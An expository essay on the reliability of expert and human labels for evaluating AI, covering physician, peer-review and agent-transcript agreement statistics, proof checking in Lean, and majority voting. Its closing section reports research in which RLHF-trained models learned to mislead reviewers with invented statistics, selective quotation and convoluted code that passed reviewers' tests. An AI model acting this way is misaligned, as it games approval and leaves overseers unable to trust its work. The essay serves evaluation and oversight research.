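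Choosing the physicians more carefully might not have helped much. Individual physicians' consistent harshness or leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and when Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who graded within their own specialty were no more likely to agree, but that test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

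They attribute most of the remaining variation, 81.8% of the total, to noise in the physicians' judgement. This seems too strong, since their model has no separate term for the quality of each reply, and some replies meet a criterion that others fail. They also could not tell how often a physician would contradict their own earlier label, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a pathology experiment that did test this. When pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed, they repeated their diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline abnormality.

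*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians label 911 of the same items. They agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.512, which means they disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. But their scores for the same case still differed by 0.235 on average, where a perfect reply scores 1. These differences partly cancel out over many cases, but on a single case the choice of physician could easily turn a good score into a mediocre one.

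More time per item does not remove the problem either. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model, and they took over an hour per comparison on average. Each expert's verdict counted as 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts was then

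agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|,

so a tie against a clear preference counted as half agreement. The average was 71%. An automated judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

Some of the disagreement among experts in GDPval is about taste, since they could weigh style and layout as well as accuracy. More worryingly, they agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If that pattern has continued, experts would agree less about the stronger models of 2026 than about the 2025 models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested.

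Expert panels also disagree with each other. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Rejections were more consistent, as each committee accepted only about one in six of the papers that the other rejected.

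The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the duplicated papers. Many of these were close calls, and the rate falls to 16.0% if it doesn't count as a disagreement when one committee weakly accepted a paper and the other rejected it but marked it as nearly good enough. A conference has to draw a line somewhere among papers of similar merit, so a split decision doesn't prove that either committee misread the paper, but it does make "accepted" a poor gold label for "good".

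The table compares these rates with those expected by chance. The chance figures for HealthBench and NeurIPS assume reviewers kept their overall approval rates but ignored what they were judging. For GDPval, 50% is the highest possible rate of chance disagreement under its scoring rule, so the true reduction relative to chance may be smaller.

| Experts' task | Disagreement | Disagreement by chance | Reduction |
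|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: does the reply meet the criterion? | 22.5% | 35.4% | 36% |
| GDPval: which piece of work is better? | 29.2% | at most 50% | at most 42% |
| NeurIPS 2014: accept the paper? | 25.9% | 38.7% | 33% |
| NeurIPS 2021: accept the paper? | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% |

In nearly all of these very different tasks, experts disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance. The tasks deliberately involved hard or borderline judgements, and experts would surely agree more often on routine ones. But developers tend to pay for experts when the judgement is hard.

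### When expert labels hide a bad model

Low agreement among experts makes it difficult to tell how good a model is. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared very unreliable expert ratings of classroom teaching with ratings from GPT models and from encoders, a type of language model often used to classify text. By standard metrics, the encoders appeared better than people on every task. But methods that accounted for the unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models' ratings and the people's.

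Suppose, for example, that two experts' ratings of teaching have a correlation of only 0.25, and their errors are independent. Each expert's ratings then have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with the true quality of the teaching. Even a perfect model would have a correlation of only 0.5 with one expert's ratings, which looks mediocre. A much worse model that reached 0.3 would look "super-human", because it matched the experts better than they matched each other. Its correlation with true quality would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, slightly better than a single expert's but far from dependable.

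Even this calculation is too optimistic if the experts share a bias. A model can then score higher by copying that bias, because the usual metrics count agreement with the experts as accuracy. Hardy estimated that adding the GPT models' labels to a process with human raters would make the ratings worse. On some tasks, however, the encoders could cut human costs by 80% and reduce bias, so unreliable expert labels can keep evaluators from recognizing a useful model as well as a bad one.

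Training experts helps on average, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular expert is accurate. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites Bergin and colleagues' study of 1,324 evaluators who had just finished training in classroom observation. Each rated four ten-minute videos. Accuracy was high overall but varied considerably between individuals.

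### Experts and stronger systems

When a model can do things that no available expert can, more expert time may not produce a trustworthy label. Mathematics reached this point in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Referees cannot read new mathematics nearly that fast.

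OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this normal for research at this level.

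Human mathematicians make such mistakes too, and referees miss some of them. The startup Axiom Math recently translated the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, into a form a computer can check. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Checking by hand can also take years. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it in November 2026.

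Such checks use a proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier steps. To use Lean, the most popular one, a person or a model writes a theorem's statement and proof as code. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, so nobody has to trust the author or follow the argument. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result they use.

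About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The three withdrawn papers had none. Formalizing the whole faulty argument in Lean would have revealed the wrong sign before OpenAI published it.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what the author meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean begins "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

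Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that slip, because a false statement has no valid proof. A wrong statement is more dangerous when it is true. If somebody tried to fix the theorem by adding conditions that no numbers could meet, Lean would accept a trivial proof of it. The code would pass every check without proving anything about Fermat's equation.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 results, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a pipeline that recorded every paper with working Lean code as "proved" would store some false labels.

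People also have to run the check, which is not always simple. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. But for most results, a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one is the more likely problem.

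### When checking is easier than producing

Experts can sometimes oversee a system that is better than they are, because checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. For example, most people would have to try many possibilities to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they need only one multiplication to check the answer 83 × 97.

For example, one of OpenAI's October results is a 199-page proof, produced by a model, that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Very few people could have found the proof, and a specialist would need a long time to read it. But the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is "little room for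 rigging". Someone who understands those nine lines can rely on the computer to check the proof.

Axiom Math's version of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder for a person to check. The theorem lists every group of a certain basic kind, so its statement depends on the definitions of everything on the list. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines of code, most of them in an AI-written library outside Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence, but it comes from the system under review.

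That is one reason some specialists want to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. They have some grounds for concern. The formal versions of 26 textbooks that Meta released in May 2026 turned out to be full of errors, though Quanta Magazine reports that experts were satisfied with later work by Anthropic and Axiom Math.

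In mathematics, the expert's job is changing from following every step of a proof to judging what the result means and explaining it. Journals have begun to publish papers produced this way. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system writes a proof in Lean, a separate program checks it, and mathematicians add a readable explanation.

Most oversight has no equivalent of Lean. No program can establish that medical advice suits a patient or that a legal argument is sound. For software, the nearest common substitute is a set of tests, but the audits of SWE-bench Verified showed that tests often fail to check the behavior they were meant to check. A developer in these fields still has to rely on an expert to judge the work, even when the model that produced it may be more capable than the expert.

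### What an expert's label warrants

An expert's label deserves more weight than a lay reviewer's when someone has tested both on similar items and the expert did better. A standard rule for combining independent answers to a yes-or-no question gives each reviewer the weight

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)),

assuming that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that each reviewer is equally accurate whichever one is true. An expert with a tested accuracy of 90% gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay reviewer with 70% gets 0.85. The expert therefore outweighs two lay reviewers who disagree, but three of them together would narrowly outweigh the expert. A reviewer with an accuracy of 50% gets no weight, whatever their qualifications.

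The accuracy in this rule has to come from a test on the kind of item in question, and a test often covers only a narrow range. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a classic finding about clinical reasoning, that a physician's performance on one case does not predict their performance on the next. A handful of test items is therefore weak evidence of an expert's accuracy, especially if the items are clear-cut and the expert will be judging borderline ones. A developer who wants to rely on an engineer's reviews of long agent transcripts should test that engineer on long transcripts with known flaws, including flaws as subtle as the current model could produce.

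A pipeline should not treat an expert's label as correct by default outside the range where the expert has been tested. The outsiders in GPQA were experts too, but their qualifications helped them little outside their own fields. An untested expert's label may still be the best evidence available, but the pipeline should store it as an opinion that needs support and should not mark a model wrong based on it alone.

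## What does disagreement between reviewers show?

The obvious way to support one reviewer's label is to ask a second reviewer. When a question has one right answer and two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show which one, or whether more care, a clearer rule or a third reviewer would resolve it. It is also easy to misjudge how much reviewers disagree.

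### Agreement by chance

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 agent transcripts and each flag 50 as harmful, but only 10 transcripts are on both lists.

| | B flagged | B did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A did not flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers gave the same label to 920 of 1,000 transcripts, a raw agreement of 92%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from transcripts that neither of them flagged. Both flagged 10 of the 90 transcripts that at least one of them flagged. Someone who flagged nothing would agree with either reviewer 95% of the time.

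Cohen's kappa, the measure used for the physicians in the previous section, has the formula

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two reviewers' labels were unrelated, both would flag a transcript 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and neither would flag it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The person who flagged nothing would get a kappa of 0. A kappa of 0.16 is low, but the reviewers did respond to something in the transcripts, since by chance they would have had only two or three flags in common.

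Kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely differ, because chance agreement is high when one label is much more common than the other. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that get one of the two labels. By this formula, chance agreement for the 1,000 transcripts is only 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.91.

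So the same labels score 0.16 on one accepted statistic and 0.91 on another. A team that publishes only one of them can make its reviewers look poor or excellent. The table of counts is harder to misread. For a safety team, the most important fact in it is probably that each reviewer did not flag 40 of the 50 transcripts that the other thought harmful.

### Why reviewers disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychology and survey research to separate the causes of disagreement. For reviewer i, item j and occasion t, they add up four parts:

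score = μ_j (the truth) + β_j (the item's difficulty) + ρ_i (the reviewer's tendencies) + σ_ijt (momentary lapses).

An S-shaped curve, such as the one reward models use, converts the score into the probability that the reviewer gives the correct label. Tiredness that lowers the score from 2 to 1 lowers that probability from 88% to 73%. If the item is one point harder, the same tiredness lowers the probability from 73% to 50%, a larger drop.

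Chew and colleagues illustrate the parts with simple statements. A distracted reviewer may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next. A reviewer without medical knowledge may reject a correct claim about vitamin D both times. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult for anyone, because "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage.

All of this assumes that each item has the same true answer for everyone. For questions of taste or value, Chew and colleagues give each reviewer a personal truth, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the gap between that reviewer's settled view of the item and the shared one. Two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may give the same answer every time they are asked.

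An unclear rubric (written instructions that leave some cases open) has no term of its own in these equations. If reviewers guess at what the instructions mean, the item looks difficult. If each reviewer consistently applies their own reading, the result looks like a difference of outlook. The labels alone can't distinguish an unclear rubric from a difficult item or a difference of outlook, so somebody has to change the conditions and ask again. The checks and remedies below draw partly on Chew and colleagues' suggestions.

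| Cause | Typical pattern | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Scattered items, and the reviewer gives a different answer the second time | Repeat the item later without showing the first label | Shorter sessions, breaks, random item order, a second reader |
| Ambiguous item | Many reviewers split or waver on this item, but not on similar ones | Ask for reasons, and see whether more context settles it | Supply the missing context, or record the item as uncertain |
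| Unclear rubric | Reviewers split on a whole class of items | Write down the missing rule and have the same people relabel | Correct the rubric and relabel every item it affects |
| Different outlook | Reviewers accept the same facts and the same rule but still give different answers | Ask again after settling the facts and the rule | Keep the different answers, or decide openly whose judgement counts |

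A stable disagreement may also mean that one reviewer knows less than the other or is stricter about everything. Training and practice on shared examples can help. A later section explains how to estimate each reviewer's accuracy from the votes.

Chew and colleagues tried their model on a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four people labelled whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down why. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had given it. They usually said yes, even to labels they had not chosen.

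When Chew and colleagues treated the group's consensus as the truth, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items than on other items. This is partly a result of their definition, because they classed an item as ambiguous if reviewers had accepted more than one label for it. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the reviewer who gave it later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Reviewers seem to have been comfortable with their own readings of the sentences they disagreed about.

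Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came more from stable differences between people than from difficult items, but their evidence is mixed. If people had different outlooks, certain pairs of reviewers should consistently accept or reject each other's labels. This happened to some extent, but the variance between pairs was only 0.23, compared with 0.94 between items and 1.16 for how readily each person accepted labels overall. Someone who rejects many explanations may just have a higher standard for what makes sense. Four people are also too few to reveal much about how outlooks vary.

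Even a strong pattern would not prove both sides are right. Chew and colleagues point out that two reviewers may agree because they use the same bad shortcut or learned from the same examples. Experts may also cluster on one side of a question and novices on the other.

### What a clearer rule fixes

Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested the effect of a missing rule almost by accident. For *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, they built a benchmark of chatbot conversations and requirements drawn from regulations such as the EU's data protection law. A model labelled each requirement "yes" (met), "no" (not met) or "not applicable". Three of the researchers then labelled 75 items without seeing the model's answers.

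The three reviewers had the text of each requirement but not the conditions under which it applied. Suppose a chatbot never tells a customer how long it will keep their data. The right label is "no" if the conversation triggers a duty to tell them, and "not applicable" otherwise. A reviewer who doesn't know what triggers the duty has to guess. Kappas for pairs of reviewers were between 0.49 and 0.60. In 12 of the 18 cases where the model's label differed from the reviewers' most common answer, the model had chosen "no" and a reviewer had chosen "not applicable".

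Reviewers contested 38 of the 75 items. Pitis and colleagues set aside three on which the reviewers had unanimously disagreed with the model, and had all three reviewers relabel the other 35 with the conditions written out. Kappa for the three pairs of reviewers was then 0.73, 0.74 and 0.91 on items that had been among the most disputed. Most of the original disagreement therefore probably came from the rubric, not from the reviewers' values or carelessness.

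Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. People who disagree because of a slip will often agree on a second attempt, and Pitis and colleagues had no comparison group that relabelled the items without the extra conditions. Even with the clearer rubric, the reviewers didn't fully agree with the model, and their kappas with its labels on the 35 items were only 0.57 to 0.61. After the second round, all three reviewers still rejected the model's label on 5 of the original 75 items. Those five are much better candidates for real errors in the benchmark than the 38 contested items were.

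Im's experiment had a less encouraging result. Im tested AI agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and can change records in a database. In one episode, the agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, even though the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel it. Im and a colleague from the same company separately labelled 120 episodes on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

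| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Handled the request correctly | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Right decision about changing the database | 75.0% | 0.477 |
| Followed the policy, before a meeting on the criteria | 65.0% | 0.317 |
| Followed the policy, after the meeting | 74.2% | 0.306 |

The two reviewers had low agreement about the policy, so they met to settle what the question meant. They decided to judge the situation at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then fixed the problem would count as compliant. They then relabelled all 120 episodes separately. Raw agreement rose by nine percentage points, but kappa stayed about the same because both reviewers now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. AC1 nearly doubled, from 0.315 to 0.595.

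Counts recovered from the published statistics show that, after the meeting, one reviewer found policy violations in 20 episodes and the other in 37. They agreed on 13 of these, so the new criterion clearly had not led them to identify the same violations.

The two reviewers disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes, and on 80 labels in total. They met again to settle these disputes, a process called adjudication, and wrote a justification for each decision. They could have left items unresolved but didn't. The final labels contain 37 policy violations. Both reviewers had already found 13 of these, so the other 24 must have come from the 31 episodes where only one reviewer had seen a violation. The reviewer who had seen the violation therefore usually prevailed.

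This fits the idea that much of the disagreement came from violations that one reviewer had overlooked, which a better definition would not prevent. But the two reviewers settled their own disputes, and one may simply have persuaded the other. Im sensibly addressed this by repeating the main analysis with only the labels on which the reviewers had independently agreed. The conclusions about requests and database changes held, but the ranking of automated evaluators on policy did not, and Im makes no claim about it.

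*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that instruction works better on misunderstandings than on oversights. The study followed two professional teams who looked for 22 persuasion techniques in internet memes. Two reviewers labelled each meme separately and then agreed on a joint answer with a third person. Every week, an expert checked a sample of the joint answers and discussed the mistakes with the team.

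The expert found 1,102 techniques that the teams had missed, 706 that they had wrongly reported and 193 that they had confused with another technique. Wrong reports tended to come in bursts and fell quickly after feedback, which suggests that reviewers had misunderstood a definition and then learned it. Missed techniques continued throughout the project, and a reviewer who knows what a "thought-terminating cliché" is can still fail to notice one.

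In one of the teams, Bassi and colleagues also compared reviewers' weekly kappa with each other to their weekly kappa with the expert. When reviewers agreed more with each other, they did not reliably agree more with the expert, but with only about 13 weeks of data, the researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship. Discussion seemed to help, since kappa with the expert was 0.13 to 0.38 for individual reviewers and 0.46 to 0.61 for their joint answers. However, the expert was checking those joint answers, which may have made the expert more inclined to agree with them.

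### What more reviewers add

Many teams skip the diagnosis and take a majority vote. This works well when reviewers make independent mistakes. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

A majority of five reviewers who are each right 70% of the time is therefore right about 84% of the time. Now suppose all the reviewers share one misreading that makes them wrong on 20% of the items, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each reviewer is still right 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 98.4% of the time on the items without the misreading, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.984 = 78.7%.

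| Number of reviewers | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared misreading on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| 15 | 95.0% | just under 80% |

Accuracy would approach 100% as the team added reviewers if their errors were independent, but the shared misreading caps it at 80%. Going from five reviewers to fifteen triples the cost and raises accuracy by just over one percentage point. The money would be better spent on finding out what everyone is misreading.

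The group with the shared misreading looks much more reliable. If half the items are truly bad and errors are equally likely in both directions, two reviewers with independent errors agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items, for a kappa of 0.16. Two reviewers with the shared misreading agree on all of the misread items and 78% of the others, or 82.5% overall, for a kappa of 0.65. A manager who chose between the groups by kappa would pick the one whose majority vote is less accurate.

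Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Unanimity is still useful evidence, as a second test by Pitis and colleagues shows. They compared three people's labels with those of a panel of AI models on items from their training data. The models matched the human answer on 46 of the 48 items where all three people agreed, and on 15 of the 21 where only two did. This suggests that a two-to-one vote deserves much less confidence than a unanimous one. It doesn't prove that the unanimous labels were right, since people and models can also misread an item in the same way.

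A majority vote can also do harm when most reviewers miss the same kind of fault. In Anthropic's experiment on live approval, people blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If five people with that rate voted independently, a majority would block only about 2%. Blocking every command that at least one of the five refused would catch 52%, but it would also stop more safe commands. If each person wrongly refused 2% of the safe commands, the group would refuse nearly 10%. That may well be acceptable when dangerous actions are rare but seriously harmful, and in that case a single refusal is reason enough to review the command again.

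Differences in expertise create a similar problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, notes that majority voting can fail on complex tasks where experts are outnumbered. If only one of five reviewers knows enough to spot a subtle security hole, an equally weighted vote discards that reviewer's knowledge.

### Noise or legitimate viewpoints?

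Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object more fundamentally to majority votes. In *The Consensus Trap*, they reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from seven research conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that pipelines erase legitimate viewpoints by treating reviewers as faulty sensors and their disagreement as noise.

People's backgrounds affect what they notice and what they find harmful. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that people from a region often object to exaggerated depictions of it that outsiders accept as representative. When groups disagree, a majority vote favors whichever group has more reviewers. The usual agreement statistics make this worse, because a manager can raise them by removing reviewers who dissent. Crowdworkers know that dissenters can be removed, and some give the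 answer they think the client wants because they fear losing their pay.

Suppose 20% of the available reviewers belong to a group that recognises a coded insult, and nobody else does. If a pipeline picks five reviewers at random for each item and uses the majority label, members of the group will form a majority only 6% of the time, so the gold label will be "harmless" the other 94%. Adding reviewers would make a majority from the group even less likely. About a third of the five-person panels would have no member of the group, so even a pipeline that preserved disagreement would record none from those panels.

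Munir and colleagues recommend keeping the range of reviewers' answers, recording their reasons, and giving experts from the affected community the final say on sensitive items. They cite a system that predicts how juries with different makeups would label the same content. Changing the jury's makeup altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that reviewers disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI answers, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Developers nevertheless usually train reward models on one reviewer's choice or a single consensus label.

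The best reply is that disagreement often comes from a mistake, even when it looks like a difference of viewpoint. Even *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), which is about how to evaluate models on subjective questions, notes that people also disagree about facts because they misread the guidelines or lose focus. Reviewers in the governance experiment resolved most of their disputes once they had the missing conditions. If one reviewer sees that an agent deleted a test and another misses it, preserving the second reviewer's perspective has no benefit.

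Some of the evidence in *The Consensus Trap* also supports this. Munir and colleagues mention a study of conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71%, and say that only discussion among local experts could resolve it. If discussion did resolve it, many of the reviewers must have lacked context that the others could explain. That is a good argument against majority votes, but it doesn't show that several answers were equally right.

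Collecting more labels doesn't by itself show why reviewers disagree. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), earlier research on sentence pairs like those in Chew and colleagues' dataset found that disagreement persisted as researchers collected more labels, and that noise alone could not explain it. But a steady 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people firmly hold one view and 40% the other, or that everyone is unsure and gives the majority answer 60% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, whereas asking new people would produce the same split either way.

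The other part of the reply is that an agent's request to merge code needs one answer, because a pipeline can't half-approve it. This is compatible with a milder version of Munir and colleagues' position, which *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls weak perspectivism. Under this version, a pipeline can take account of differences between reviewers, and even give some reviewers more weight, but still produce a single label. Strong perspectivism keeps the different answers in the model's output. A pipeline can also store the votes behind a single decision, so that it can act on one answer without discarding the others.

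*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model designed to remove careless labels but keep consistent differences between groups, using information about reviewers' backgrounds. On artificial data with such differences built in, it recovered the correct answers better than traditional methods of combining votes. In real data, however, a group may consistently disagree with others because its members share a mistake, and the model could keep that mistake as if it were a legitimate viewpoint. Someone also has to choose the groups, and the important differences may not match any category the team recorded.

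Nobody has drawn a clear line between questions with one answer and questions with several. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* notes that people disagree even on supposedly objective tasks such as medical diagnosis. But a team can often avoid classifying a whole item by splitting the question. For the transcript with the deleted test, one label can record whether the agent reported the deletion, and another can record how serious the omission was. If reviewers disagree about whether the agent reported it, they should go back to the transcript and find the relevant line. If they agree on the facts but still disagree about how serious the omission was, rereading probably won't help, and a majority vote would only show which view is more common among the people the team happened to hire.

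## Can a model's outputs persuade reviewers to give wrong labels?

Reviewers sometimes agree on a wrong label because the same output misled all of them. When they judge an AI system's answer, they often read the system's own argument for it, which may be convincing even if the answer is wrong. Fatigue explains some careless approvals, but a convincing argument can also mislead reviewers who are alert and trying hard.

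In experiments, people often accept wrong answers when shown a model's arguments for them, and their labels move towards a model's suggestions if they see the suggestions first. We know less about how often ordinary training makes models more misleading, because the best-known experiment on this had serious flaws.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) become misleading when nobody intends it. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented the first systematic study of this problem under what they considered a standard training pipeline. Earlier researchers had told models to deceive people or trained them on data designed to make them misbehave.

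They distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is 1 if a reviewer with limited time approves the answer. The training reward, the only one the model receives during training, is an inexpensive automatic prediction of human approval. A model can raise the training reward by giving better answers or by exploiting flaws in the prediction. If reviewers share those flaws, the human reward will rise too, even if the true reward doesn't.

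Wen and colleagues tested whether a model's outputs can persuade reviewers to give wrong labels, using two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (under 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark, which averages 34 tests per problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements.

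For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming. Reviewers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 between reviewers. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with reviewers' judgements.

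Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it had a large effect on the reviewers.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

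The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Reviewers didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose much less.

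### Worse than a coin toss?

Reviewers had an error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice, which suggests that they would have done better by guessing. The researchers sampled 100 questions that the model got right both times, 100 that it got wrong both times, and 50 on which its correctness had changed. They then weighted the results to match the full set, so the sampling doesn't suggest that they picked questions likely to fool people.

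The model was right about half the time, so a reviewer who approved answers at random, or who always answered "not sure" (which counted as disapproval), would also be wrong about half the time. An error rate above 50% therefore means that reviewers approved wrong answers more often than right ones. If exactly half the answers were right, and reviewers approved 65.1% of the wrong ones, they approved only about 48% of the right ones. Reversing every label would have cut the error rate to 41.5%, though a developer without an answer key couldn't have known that.

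This result is fragile, however. With 250 questions, the margin of error is at least six percentage points, so the 58.5% error rate is only just distinguishable from 50%. The reviewers were also close to guessing before the training, when they were wrong 42.9% of the time, which is unsurprising because most people would need about fifteen minutes to read the passage properly. It is safer to conclude that the reviewers' labels were no better than chance, rather than worse.

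### How the outputs misled people

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics on the benefits to the British and American economies, and the reviewer agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also quoted real sentences selectively, which could mislead even reviewers who checked the quotations against the passage. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes drifted into defending the other option, and reviewers noticed.

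The trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. For one problem, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program it wrote before training passed 58.3%. But the earlier program was neatly divided into parts, so a reviewer could easily find the mistake. The later program had such tangled loops and conditions that reviewers who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

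### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and finds that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

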